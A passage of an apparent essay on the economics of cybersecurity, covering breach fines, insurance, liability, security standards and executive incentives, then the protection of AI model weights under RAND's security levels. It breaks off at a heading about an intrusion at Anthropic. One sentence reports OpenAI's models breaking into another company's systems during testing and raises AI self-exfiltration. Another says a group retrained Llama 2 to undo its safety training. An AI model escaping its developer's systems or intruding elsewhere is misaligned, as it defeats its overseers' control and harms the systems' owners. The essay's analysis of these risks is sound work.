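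The US Department of Health and Human Services lists every breach of health data that affects 500 people or more. Organisations reported more than 700 of these in 2024. That year, the department closed 22 cases with a payment. Some of those cases did not involve a breach, so the chance of paying for a breach was at most about 3%.

The PIPC seems to fine companies much more often. It received 307 breach reports in 2024. Between Coupang's fine on June 11, 2026 and a decision on August 26, it fined at least nine companies. It announced fines for three small cases in July (PIPC, 2026), one of 54 billion won for the telecoms company KT (PIPC, 2026), and fines totalling about 13 billion won for the retailer GS Retail and three other businesses (PIPC, 2026). At the 2024 rate, about 64 reports would arrive in that time, which suggests that about 14% of reported breaches lead to a fine. The true share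 is lower if companies now report more breaches, and higher if the PIPC issued other fines in that period. Many of the fines are tiny. The three companies in the July decision paid 706 million won between them, or roughly $160,000 each.

The next table gives the expected fine if the example company pays the same share of its turnover as Capita, Coupang or Equifax did, or the GDPR's 4% maximum. All amounts are in millions of dollars per breach.

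| Chance of a fine | As for Capita ($12 million) | As for Coupang ($19 million) | 4% maximum ($80 million) | As for Equifax ($337 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (UK, reported cyberattacks) | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| 3% (US health data) | 0.35 | 0.56 | 2.4 | 10 |
| 14% (South Korea) | 1.6 | 2.6 | 11 | 47 |
| 100% | 12 | 19 | 80 | 337 |

The expected fine reaches the $50 million needed only if every breach leads to the 4% maximum or to a payment like Equifax's. If a breach has a 3% chance of leading to a fine like Coupang's, fines add about $1,400 a year per project to the value of the strong programme, compared with the $125,000 needed.

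The first three rows probably understate the chance of a fine for a breach like the example company's. A breach that does $100 million of harm to others is far more likely to interest a regulator than the average reported breach, which may affect a few hundred people. An executive at a company with millions of customers might reasonably put the chance at 50% or more. But fines the size of those Capita and Coupang paid would be too small even if they were certain.

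The most promising combination is South Korea's chance of having to pay after a breach with payments as large as Equifax's, because at that size a 15% chance would be enough. South Korea's new 10% maximum would be $200 million for the example company. If a quarter of breaches led to that maximum, the expected fine would be $50 million. With the full reduction for earlier investment, it would be enough if about 18% of breaches did. So far, the PIPC has stayed well below its limits. Coupang's fine was about 44% of the 960 billion won maximum calculated by The Asia Business Daily, though that calculation doesn't exclude unrelated sales.

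### Whether fines and disclosure laws change behaviour

Researchers know less about fines than about disclosure laws, which require a company to tell people when it has lost their data. American states adopted these laws at different times from 2003 onwards, so researchers can compare states that had a law with those that did not yet.

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti, 2011) estimates the laws' effect using reports of identity theft made to the FTC from 2002 to 2009. It found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. Companies may have improved their security, or people who received a letter about a breach may have protected themselves sooner, and the data can't separate the two. Even if the whole reduction came from better security, it would be small compared with the effect of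 the strong programme, which halves the chance of a breach.

In a paper for the 2019 WEIS workshop, Raviv Murciano-Goroff used the age of the software on companies' web servers as a sign of how much care they took with security, since old versions have known flaws. Disclosure laws led companies to use only slightly newer software.

Hospitals provide some evidence on how companies respond when a law rewards a particular security measure. Many disclosure laws exempt encrypted data, because a thief can't read it without the key. Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker reported in 2011 that hospitals with encryption software were no less likely than others to have a publicised loss of data. They were more likely to have one involving fraud or lost equipment, perhaps because staff who knew the data was encrypted took less care. In a 2014 study of American healthcare organisations, Juhee Kwon and Eric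 Johnson found that among security investments made before a breach, voluntary ones reduced later failures more than those forced by outside pressure. Organisations that invest voluntarily may be better managed, so the comparison doesn't prove that pressure makes spending less effective.

Fines are harder to study. Large ones are rare, and every company in a country faces the same maximum at the same time, so there is no obvious comparison group. British regulators have told the government that the £17 million maximum for essential services is too low to deter some companies, according to *Enforcement*, but this is only their opinion, and a higher maximum would give them more power. South Korea's new maximum may eventually provide better evidence, because it treats breaches affecting more than 10 million people differently from smaller ones. Researchers could compare the security spending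 of companies with just over and just under 10 million customers.

The small effects of disclosure laws don't show that fines would fail. By the calculation above, most companies have never faced an expected fine large enough to change their decision. Finding no effect from existing fines would therefore be consistent with theory.

### Lawsuits, repairs and lost customers

A breach costs a company much more than the fine, and some executives would say that these other costs already give it enough reason to be careful. Coupang, for example, announced compensation worth 1.685 trillion won after its breach, according to Herald Business. That is about four times its fine, and the two together come to 4.7% of its 2025 revenue. The same share of the example company's turnover is $94 million, almost as much as the harm its breach does to others.

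Coupang paid the compensation in coupons worth 50,000 won for each member, and unused coupons cost the company nothing. But even if the coupons cost Coupang only half their face value, the equivalent for the example company would be $56 million, still enough to make the strong programme worth buying. Where companies reliably compensate customers on this scale, regulators have little need for large fines.

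The example company's $50 million private loss already includes repairs and lost customers, so they don't strengthen this argument. Only payments that transfer some of the external harm back to the company, such as fines and compensation, can change its decision.

Equifax is the best case for the view that American settlements are large enough. The credit bureau holds financial records on most American adults, and intruders took the data of about 147 million people in 2017. By the spring of 2019, the breach had cost Equifax about $1.4 billion. It had set aside about half of that for lawsuits and government claims, and the rest included investigations, legal fees and new technology. Its insurance covered $125 million. Its share price fell by about a third in the week after the announcement, cutting the company's value by about $6 billion, and took around two years to recover.

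The relevant amount for this test is the $575 million settlement, of which $300 million went to a fund for consumers and $275 million to federal and state authorities. It could have risen to $700 million if consumers had claimed more. The settlement works out at about $3.90 per person affected. It also paid $25 an hour to people who could document the time they had lost. At that rate, if 16% of the people affected had each spent an hour checking their accounts or freezing their credit, the value of their lost time alone would equal the whole settlement.

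Whether the settlement covered the harm therefore depends on how many people responded to the breach and how many became victims of fraud. In 2020, American prosecutors charged four members of the Chinese military with the theft. If they wanted the data for spying, there may have been little identity theft, and $575 million could be more than consumers lost. That comparison leaves out any harm to national security, which nobody has a good way to measure in dollars.

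Equifax lost little business after its breach. Its revenue rose from $3.36 billion in 2017 to $3.41 billion in 2018. Growth slowed from about 7% to 1.5%, a difference of nearly $0.2 billion in revenue, and a weaker mortgage market probably explains some of the slowdown. Equifax's main customers are banks and other lenders. The people whose data it lost had mostly never chosen to deal with it, so unlike Coupang's shoppers, they could not take their business elsewhere.

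So the settlement may have been large enough in Equifax's case, but few breaches lead to one like it. T-Mobile settled with its customers for about $4.60 per person, slightly more than Equifax paid, but the total was only 0.4% of T-Mobile's revenue.

A larger penalty might not have prevented the Equifax breach. The intruders used a flaw for which a free fix had been available since March 2017. According to the FTC, Equifax's security team ordered staff to install the fix within 48 hours, but nobody made sure that they did. Installing it would have cost very little compared with $1.4 billion, so the company failed to protect its own money as well as other people's data. A larger expected fine gives executives more reason to pay for people to check such work, but it has much less effect when they believe the work has already been done.

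## Choosing a remedy when fines are not enough

A fine comes after a breach, often years later, and can't take more from a company than it has. Boards and lawmakers have other tools, which correct different errors in the executive's calculation. To choose between them, they need to know which error caused the low spending.

### Insurance

An insurer turns a rare loss into a yearly bill. If one covered the example company's whole private loss from every breach and charged exactly the average cost, the premium would be $10 million a year without a security programme and $5 million with the basic one. The executive would no longer have to guess the average from a handful of past breaches, because an insurer with thousands of customers has more data. The premium would also be due in years without a breach, so it would affect the executive's bonus. The basic programme costs $2.5 million and takes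 $5 million off the premium, so with full insurance it would raise that bonus by $25,000 a year instead of lowering it by about $6,100.

The strong programme would still not be worth its extra cost, because the insurer covers only the company's own losses.

Real insurance costs more than the average loss. *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026) reports that American insurers spent 53% of their 2025 cyber premiums on claims and legal defence. Customers therefore paid about $1.89 for each dollar insurers spent on those two things.

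The benefit to security also depends on the premium falling when security improves. If the insurer sets premiums by size and industry alone, a fully insured company that buys the basic programme spends $2.5 million and saves nothing. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) describes a study by Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen that suggests many insurers are closer to this case. In a large broker's American data, Ning found that companies' security scores made no meaningful difference to their premiums. Insurers relied on applicants' own answers to questionnaires and limited their risk mainly by capping payouts.

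Cyber insurance prices can even fall while the risk rises. Hinton reports that the insurer Chubb had about 10 claims per 100 policies among customers with revenue of $1 billion or more, averaging $4.4 million, compared with 15 averaging $2.2 million in 2024. The expected claim cost per policy therefore rose by a third, from $330,000 to $440,000. Businesses have also been reporting more incidents, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026). Yet American cyber insurance prices had fallen for eight quarters in a row by early 2026, so an executive who judged the risk by the price of insurance would have thought it was shrinking.

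#### Large and simultaneous losses

An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million claim, expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will pay more than twice that in fewer than one year in 500. Suppose instead that all the customers use the same cloud provider and claim only when that provider fails. The insurer then pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. It needs investors to put up the $10 billion, and if they want 5% a year for the risk, that adds $500 million to its yearly costs. Although no single customer has become riskier, the premium per customer rises from $100,000 to $600,000.

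Three companies run more than 60% of the world's cloud infrastructure, and each had a significant outage in 2025 (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026, *Cyber insurance unpacked*). The $200 billion event that Henderson and colleagues extrapolated from insurance claims would use up about 21 years of American cyber premiums. According to the reinsurer Swiss Re, private insurers cannot bear extreme losses of this kind (Hinton, 2026, *Swiss Re*).

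So insurers limit what they pay. Suppose the example company's policy pays at most $100 million per breach. It fully covers nine breaches in ten, but on average it pays only $19 million of the $50 million private loss, or 38%. The company keeps most of the tail risk, the part it most needs to insure. With this policy, priced at the average claim, the basic programme adds only about $3,500 a year to the executive's bonus.

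Limits like these help explain why insurance covers only a small share of cyber losses worldwide, about 1% by an estimate that Currat and colleagues cite. Among companies that have insurance, however, it adequately covers more than 95% of the average data breach loss, according to a study of 5,500 claims by the broker Willis, reported in Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026). Many companies have no policy, including many retailers, as Denham and Marrow (2026) report in *Retailers Face Rising AI Cyberattack Threat Ahead of Black Friday, Many Uninsured*. Policies also commonly exclude war, attacks by states, physical damage and failures of power or telecommunications networks. Many pay little or nothing when a fraudster persuades an employee to send money.

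Most insurance policies also provide experts who help a company recover, but these experts can run out too during a surge of attacks. *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Satter, 2026) reports that the Israeli firm Sygnia reached its limit when an Asian client reported a breach on October 29. A company that plans to rely on recovery instead of prevention should ask its insurer who will help if hundreds of other customers call on the same day.

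#### Insuring fines

Whether a company can insure a fine depends on the country. A 2018 guide by the broker Aon and the law firm DLA Piper found that GDPR fines were generally uninsurable in 20 of 30 European jurisdictions and might be insurable only in Finland and Norway, according to Insurance Journal (2018). Even where the law clearly allows cover for civil fines, that cover excludes deliberate wrongdoing and gross negligence, according to DLA Piper's *The price of data security* (2020). The law firm Stewarts writes in *Deciphering the insurability of GDPR fines* that no court has settled the question for England and Wales. Policies there often promise to pay fines "to the extent insurable by law", so a customer may pay for cover that the insurer later refuses to honour.

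Insurance could make a fine more effective for the example executive. With an uninsured $500 million fine for one breach in ten, the strong programme leaves the executive $36,000 a year worse off. If an insurer covers both the private loss and the fine, and checks which programme the company has, the strong programme lowers the premium by $5 million a year. That equals the programme's extra cost, so the executive loses nothing by choosing it. If the insurer doesn't check, the usual objection to insuring fines holds, because the company escapes its punishment and the fine has no effect on security.

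#### Whether insured companies become safer

*Ahead of the Breach* (Oyima-Antseleve, 2023) compared security ratings of large American companies and found that insured ones tended to be riskier and more prone to attacks. Oyima-Antseleve concludes that companies use insurance as a substitute for security. But companies that know they are at risk have more reason to buy insurance, which would produce the same pattern. Ning found this, and found no evidence that companies became riskier after buying insurance.

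Evidence that insurance improves security is also weak. In one survey cited by Pain and Romanosky, 96% of companies had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them, but the survey came from a company that sells such products. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that over eight years, the best quarter of cyber insurers averaged loss ratios 29% below the market's, and attributes part of this to the security they demand and the advice they give. But an insurer can also lower its loss ratio by turning away risky customers, which doesn't improve anyone's security. The same paper notes that many scholars doubt insurers reduce harm overall, partly because criminals may prefer victims whose insurers can pay.

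On this evidence, a director can reasonably buy insurance to limit losses but shouldn't count on it to improve security. Applying may still be useful if the board learns from it that the executive's estimate of the average loss is far below the insurer's.

### Liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took too little care. Suppose that people outside the example company could recover all $100 million of their losses, and that courts treated the strong programme as proper care.

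| Yearly cost of security, breaches and compensation | Basic programme | Strong programme |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $7.5 million | $10 million |
| Strict liability | $17.5 million | $15 million |
| Negligence | $17.5 million | $10 million |

Strict liability and negligence both make the strong programme cheaper for the company. The saving is larger under negligence, because a careful company doesn't pay for the breaches that still occur. Negligence therefore works even if many victims don't sue. Under negligence, the company will choose the strong programme if victims recover at least 25% of their losses on average, compared with 50% under strict liability.

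The drawback is that a court has to decide how much care was enough. Under the classic test, which the American judge Learned Hand gave in 1947, a precaution is required if it costs less than the harm multiplied by the reduction in its probability. The strong programme costs an extra $0.25 million per project and prevents exactly $0.25 million of expected harm to others, so a court that counted only the victims' losses would excuse the company. To reach the right answer for society, the court would also have to count the company's own savings of $0.125 million, but the legal scholars Robert Cooter and Ariel Porat pointed out in 2000 that courts usually leave such savings out.

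Courts could instead judge a company by what similar companies do, but Schneier's smart company already does what everyone else does and no more. Hand rejected the defence of following common practice in a 1932 case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. Few tugs carried radios to receive weather warnings, but Hand held that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. To apply this reasoning to security, a court needs evidence of what a precaution achieves, and researchers have little.

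Strict liability is easier for courts to apply than negligence, but as with a huge fine, a bankrupt company can't pay. Both rules also depend on victims being able to trace their losses to one breach and afford a lawyer.

#### Software makers

Liability can also fall on whoever made the vulnerable software. Suppose a flaw costs each of 1,000 customers an average of $5,000 a year, and the maker could remove it for $1 million. Fixing it would save the customers $5 million in the first year, but no single customer would pay $1 million to save $5,000, and the maker saves nothing. Schneier's *Computer Security and Liability* (2004) argues that makers will fix their software only when it pays them to, and that liability can make it pay. Schneier would split the responsibility among the maker, the attacker and the network's owner, and expects makers to pass their costs on to customers.

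In the example, customers could pay $1,000 each for the fix and still be better off. Paying for a fix is a worse trade when the flaw is obscure or when customers would rather have a new feature sooner. Full liability could also force small companies and volunteers who give their software away out of the market, and customers would lose products that were worth the risk.

The EU has adopted a law that makes software makers liable for some of the damage their defective products cause. The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and counts software as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. Weak cybersecurity can count as a defect, and so can a failure to supply security updates. The maker owes the same amount even if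 a hacker also contributed to the damage. The directive exempts free and open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity.

Most of the harm discussed so far remains outside these rules. Only individuals can claim, so JLR's suppliers could not. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the destruction of personal files, but excludes purely financial losses and violations of privacy. It also applies to makers of defective products, so a company that only loses its customers' records owes nothing under it. If the example company sold a defective product and a tenth of the $100 million of external harm qualified, the strong programme would be worth $25,000 more per project, a fifth of what it needs. The directive matters more for cars, medical devices and other products that can hurt someone when they fail.

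### Minimum security standards

A regulator can require the strong security programme outright. An inspector can check for it before any breach happens, so the rule works even on a company that would hide a breach or be bankrupted by one. Nobody has to trace the victims or estimate their losses case by case.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Since September 11, 2026, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. From December 11, 2027, they will have to sell products without known exploitable flaws, choose secure default settings and provide security updates, usually for at least five years. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Makers will be able to assess most products themselves, which keeps the cost down but reduces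 independent checking.

Britain has had a narrower law for connected consumer products since April 2024. It bans easily guessed default passwords and requires makers to say how long they will supply security updates. The pending Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend existing duties for essential services to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' computer systems. Including these management companies makes sense because an intruder in one may reach all of its clients.

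The case for requiring a few basic measures is fairly strong. Pain and Romanosky cite the Identity Theft Resource Center's finding that multifactor authentication, a login that needs something more than a password, could have prevented four of the six largest breaches of 2024. Requiring the same expensive programme at every company is much harder to justify. The strong programme is worth its extra cost only where a breach does at least $100 million of total damage. At a company where the damage is $30 million, it would save $75,000 per project for an extra $250,000. Romanosky's argument that many companies already take enough care is strongest here, because a uniform rule overrides the decisions of companies that judged their risk correctly as well as those that didn't.

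The other danger is that a company can meet a security standard without becoming much safer. Auditors' demands once led companies to install firewalls that hardly worked, and the same can happen with a newer standard. If the example company paid for the strong programme but ran it so badly that the yearly chance of a breach stayed above 0.33%, the rule would cost more than it saved.

Boards may not notice the difference. In a PwC survey cited in *Recovery And Insurability* (Hinton, 2026), 50% of chief executives and board members put compliance audits and the effectiveness of controls among the five best signs that a security strategy was working, while only 43% chose the company's financial exposure. Currat and colleagues suggest looking at results, such as how many employees are aware of the risks, as well as how often the company installs security updates. They also warn that risks could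 become more concentrated if many insurers rely on the same standards.

### Personal accountability

These remedies all act on the company, and the executive may still gain from underspending. A clawback acts on the executive by letting the board take back pay it has already awarded. The basic programme becomes worthwhile for the example executive if a large breach costs them another $624,000, so taking back about two-thirds of one earlier year's bonus would be enough. The board could also take back pay from an executive who had left, if the contract said so.

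A clawback can align the executive's interests with the shareholders', but it can't easily do more. To make the strong programme worthwhile for the executive personally, it would have to take back about $8.1 million after a large breach, which is more than eight years of bonuses. A board that wanted the strong programme could order it instead.

American stock exchanges require listed companies to have a clawback policy, but the required policy applies only when a company has to correct its accounts. Boards that want to recover executives' pay after a security breach have to add that condition themselves.

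Directors face little legal risk in the United States. Under the law of Delaware, where many large companies are registered, shareholders who sue directors for poor oversight generally have to show bad faith, such as knowingly ignoring warnings. In 2022, a Delaware judge dismissed a case against SolarWinds' directors because the shareholders had not shown bad faith. Under the EU's stricter NIS2 directive, management must approve and oversee security measures, and can be held liable for failing to. As a last resort, authorities can seek to have the chief executive of an essential organisation temporarily banned from managing it. Insurance generally can't cover such a ban, according to Araullo in *Cyber fines piling up in EMEA, but insurance may not cover them*, so the threat affects even executives whose companies would otherwise absorb the cost of a penalty.

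Prosecutors have concentrated on security chiefs. In October 2022, an American jury convicted Joe Sullivan, former security chief of the ride-hailing company Uber, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony in connection with a 2016 breach. He received three years' probation and lost an appeal in March 2025. His crimes involved hiding the breach, so the conviction gives security chiefs a strong reason to report breaches but little guidance on how much their companies should spend.

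Security chiefs complain that they have become scapegoats. Marshall Erwin, security chief at the cloud company Fastly, says in *Are cybersecurity chiefs focusing too much on legal liability* (Vasquez, 2025) that one person shouldn't be accountable without control of the decision and the money. At Fastly, the head of product or engineering decides whether to pay for a fix, and Erwin advises them. In Fastly's survey of more than 1,800 decision makers, 38% said their companies had responded to the legal risk by changing disclosure policies and adding insurance to protect security staff, neither of which makes a breach less likely.

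Erwin has an obvious stake in the question, but the complaint fits the example company. Its security chief might recommend the strong programme, and an executive whose bonus it would shrink might reject it. Punishing the security chief after a breach would not change the executive's incentives. It would be better to record the recommendation and the name of whoever rejected it. Even then, severe penalties could make executives buy far more security than the risk of a breach justifies, because they would be using the company's money to protect themselves.

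### Rules inside the company

Even without a new law, a board can start to improve the calculation by taking shared systems out of project budgets. Better protection for a login that all 20 projects share costs $250,000 a year and saves up to $2.5 million, but each project head sees only up to $125,000 of the saving and refuses to pay. An executive with a central budget would buy it because they would see the whole saving.

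Central budgets also have a weakness, because they tend to follow the company's finances, while intruders are no less of a threat in a poor year. In a 2026 survey of security chiefs by IANS and Artico Search, 78% of those with shrinking budgets blamed companywide cost-cutting (Hinton, 2026, *AI Security Spending Takes Priority. Most Budgets Stay Flat Or Shrink*).

The board could instead charge each project for its risk by deducting its expected private loss from its reported profit every year, whether or not a breach happened, and letting headquarters absorb the actual losses. The charge would be $0.5 million per project without a programme, $0.25 million with the basic one and $0.125 million with the strong one. Project heads would then choose the basic programme, which is best for the owners, and would no longer overspend out of fear that one breach would end their project. If the board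 calculated the executive's bonus in the same way, the basic programme would raise it by $25,000 a year, as full insurance does. Adding the external harm to the charge would make the strong programme the cheapest.

The charge should also reflect where an intruder could go next. A new project might have nothing worth stealing but a 1% chance of a breach each year, and a 30% chance that the breach spreads to a business that would lose $50 million. That project should pay $150,000 a year, which would give its manager a reason to separate the two systems.

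A third rule limits the company's risk of a large loss. European insurers, for example, have to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. The example company's board could apply the same odds to breaches, requiring no more than a 1 in 200 chance of losing over $100 million, a year's profit.

| | No programme | Basic programme | Strong programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of losing more than $100 million | 1 in 50 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 |
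| Average yearly cost of security and breaches | $10 million | $7.5 million | $10 million |
| Meets the limit | No | No | Yes |

Under this rule, the company chooses the strong programme. It costs the owners an average of $2.5 million a year more than the basic one but halves the chance of a very bad year. The company could instead keep the basic programme and insure the part of each breach above $100 million. The insurer would pay out an average of $3.1 million a year, so at the 53% ratio the premium would be about $5.8 million. Net of payouts, the insurance would cost about $2.7 million a year, slightly more than the extra cost of the strong programme, which would also save other people $5 million a year.

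Whether a programme passes depends on the odds the board picks as its limit. The basic programme passes at 1 in 100, so directors should agree on the limit before they learn which programme meets it.

A company can also meet a single limit and still run too high a risk of bankruptcy. If one system exposed all 20 projects and a breach cost the same in each, the basic programme would meet the 1 in 200 limit, because a breach would happen in only 1 year in 200. But one breach in ten would cost $8.2 billion. The board therefore needs a second limit, on the chance of bankruptcy, of say 1 in 10,000 a year. Even the strong programme would leave that chance at 1 in 4,000, so the company would have to separate its systems.

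All three rules rely on estimates of how likely and costly breaches are, and the executive's staff will probably supply them. A board that ties pay to those estimates should get them from someone whose pay doesn't depend on the answer.

| Error in the calculation | Remedy that addresses it | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The average loss is too low because the company has seen few breaches | Insurance with a premium that depends on security | The insurer ignores security or caps its payments |
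| Projects share systems, so one breach could ruin the company | Central budget for shared systems; limits on large losses and bankruptcy | The board considers only one limit or doesn't know what the projects share |
| The executive gains from underspending | Clawback; yearly charge for expected losses | The penalty falls on the security chief, or the executive supplies the estimates |
| Losses to customers, suppliers and the public are left out | Negligence or strict liability | Victims can't prove their losses, or the law excludes them |
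| Fines are too rare, too late or more than the company can pay | Minimum standards, with inspections before a breach | Companies tick boxes, or the rule demands too much of low-risk companies |

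## Applying the calculation to AI developers

A company that develops large AI models holds payroll files and customer records like any other company, but it also holds its models' weights. A trained model consists of these weights, which are billions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model gives good answers. Anyone who copies the weights has the whole model and needs only suitable computers to run it.

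A thief can remove the limits that the developer trained into the model. In 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, points out that the thief skips the cost of training and can then retrain the model to behave differently. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024) describes how Ladish's research group spent a few hundred dollars retraining Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published, to undo its safety training.

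The developer also has to protect its training code. Jeffrey Ladish, who once worked on Anthropic's security team and now runs the non-profit Palisade Research, thinks this code may matter even more than the weights, because a thief could use it to build a more powerful model. The code is also harder to protect, because the files are much smaller and many more employees need to read and change them. The third target is customer data, and its theft is much like data breaches at other companies.

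### Ladish's argument

In *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, Ladish explains why a sensible AI company might leave its weights poorly protected. Most start-ups neglect security, and he considers this rational because, as Venture in Security also argued, they are more likely to fail in the market than from a breach. He thinks AI companies face a similar choice, even those that are not start-ups. An incident at OpenAI once let users see the titles of other people's chats. It was embarrassing, but in Ladish's view it did not hurt the company financially at all.

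Ladish expected OpenAI to survive even the theft of GPT-4, its best model at the time. The thieves could launch a competing service, probably outside the United States, but OpenAI would go on to train the next model, which the thieves would find harder without its code and engineers. As evidence, he noted how long rivals had taken to match GPT-4, although they seemed to have enough computing power. So OpenAI had some reason to protect its weights, but a stronger reason to build and sell better models.

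The harm to everyone else could be far larger than the developer's own loss. Filan gave the example of North Korea, where AI companies may not sell their services. If its government stole a model, the developer would lose no revenue from users there, however much damage the government did with it.

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reaches the same conclusion. In it, Sella Nevo, who led the RAND Corporation's work on protecting model weights, argues that AI companies bear only a fraction of the harm from an attack. If a foreign government hid a flaw in a model to exploit in a war, the developer's profits would not suffer in peacetime. Competition further discourages security spending, because a company that spends heavily on it falls behind rivals that don't.

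The weak step in Ladish's argument is the one about survival, because a company can survive a loss that was well worth preventing. The example company would survive a $410 million breach, but the basic programme is still worth buying. Ladish's argument is much stronger when applied to the most expensive security, which is what he had in mind. He thought existing incentives might lead companies to buy enough security to stop criminals and perhaps some governments, but not the most capable governments.

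### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defined five levels of security by the attackers that each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised criminal groups and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Most attacks by governments |
| 5 | The most capable governments, when the theft is a top priority for them |

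In February 2024, Ladish guessed that most AI companies were between security levels 2 and 3. Level 3 is meant to stop groups like Lapsus$, which stole source code and 71,000 employees' usernames and passwords from the chipmaker Nvidia in 2022. Lapsus$, which Ladish described as not far from a group of teenagers, got in mainly by tricking people.

Level 5 is far more demanding. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, draft, March 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Under its design, the developer would do its research on a network with no outside connection. It would keep the weights in even more isolated "enclaves", each inside a single building, with a physical limit on how much data could leave.

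Limiting how fast data can leave helps protect a model's weights because they take up so much space. If the weights fill 2 terabytes and only 1 gigabyte an hour can leave, copying them out takes 83 days, which gives the developer time to notice. The limit does little for source code, since a gigabyte of code would get out in an hour.

The design would also slow down the developer's own work. Staff would have to move large files between sites on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model in several places. Only people with the highest of five vetting levels could enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, and staff would have to work there in pairs. Current AI chips lack some of the protections that the draft requires, and new chip features take years to develop. The same measures would make it harder for an AI model to copy itself out of the developer's systems, a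 concern that is no longer far-fetched. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during internal testing.

Nobody has a good estimate of what level 5 would cost. Ladish guessed about a third of an AI company's total budget but stressed that the figure was rough. Nevo writes that full-scale facilities would need tens of billions of dollars and probably government help. By Ladish's guess, level 5 would cost the example company about $630 million a year, a third of the $1.9 billion it spends before security. The company is worth $1 billion, so even if a theft would destroy it, level 5 would have to reduce the yearly chance of theft by 63 percentage points to be worth buying. If a theft also did $100 billion of harm to other people, a reduction of about 0.6 percentage points would justify the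 same spending for society.

Thiergart and colleagues want companies to have the option of level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months. This resembles the option to wait that Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn described, except that a company has to spend money early to keep the option open, because it can't put up a shielded building or design a chip in six months. It can still postpone much of the inconvenience of level 5.

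### What developers have promised

Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the level 5 draft, but that does not commit either company to following it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers commit to protecting weights against criminal groups and insiders, while others have made no public commitments.

Google DeepMind bases the security level it recommends on what a model can do, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its reasoning. For a model that gives significant help with certain weapons of mass destruction, DeepMind's framework recommends only level 2, partly because stronger security would slow innovation. For a model that can automate AI research, it recommends level 4 but emphasises that the whole field has to adopt it. That condition makes sense for a company worried about its competitors, but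 it also lets each company wait for the others, as in Lelarge's model.

Anthropic began applying a stricter security standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The standard was meant to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, but Anthropic did not claim that it would stop the most capable states. At the time of Nevo's essay, OpenAI had not committed to concrete security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

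### How long a model stays valuable

A model is expensive to produce but quickly loses its commercial value. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2024 that some models then in training cost about $1 billion. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), wrote in June 2026 that developers recoup much of this cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink.

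This supports Ladish's claim that a developer would survive a theft, because the stolen model would soon have lost value anyway. It also makes any security measure that delays a release very expensive. Suppose a model will earn the same amount in each of the four months before its rivals catch up, and nothing afterwards. Security work that delays the release by one month costs a quarter of those earnings. Even if the work were certain to prevent a release-day theft that would wipe out all of the model's earnings, the delay would be worthwhile only if the chance of that theft without the work was above 25%.

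A thief also gains less from stealing a model as it ages, because training an equally capable one gets cheaper. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate that the cost of training a model of given ability falls about fourfold each year. Stealing a model that cost $1 billion to train saves the thief $1 billion when the model is new, but only about $250 million a year later. A developer can therefore protect much of its investment by delaying thieves for a few months, which is much easier than keeping them out forever.

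The danger a stolen model poses to the public doesn't decline along with its commercial value. If a model can help someone make a weapon, it can still do so after a better model comes out. The theft stops adding to the danger only when people can get the same help elsewhere, for example from a model whose developer has published the weights. A company that protects each model only while it is profitable may therefore stop when a theft would still endanger the public.

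### Thefts and intrusions so far

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. None of the best-known incidents at AI developers in 2026 involved a confirmed theft of weights either. But Ladish recalled that after Meta gave researchers access to its first Llama model in 2023, someone leaked the weights online within a couple of weeks for anyone to download.

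A theft could have gone unnoticed, though, because copying weights leaves the originals in place. Ladish said that most government attacks go undetected. He based this on leaked American intelligence documents, which listed targets that mostly never appeared in public reports. He expected that someone had already stolen weights or other crucial secrets, but that is a guess.

An attacker may also be able to copy much of a model's ability without stealing its weights, through distillation, which means sending the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. American agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The easier distillation is, the less a developer gains from securing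 its weights, because a competitor can get part of what it wants by querying the model as a customer.

#### The intrusion at Anthropic

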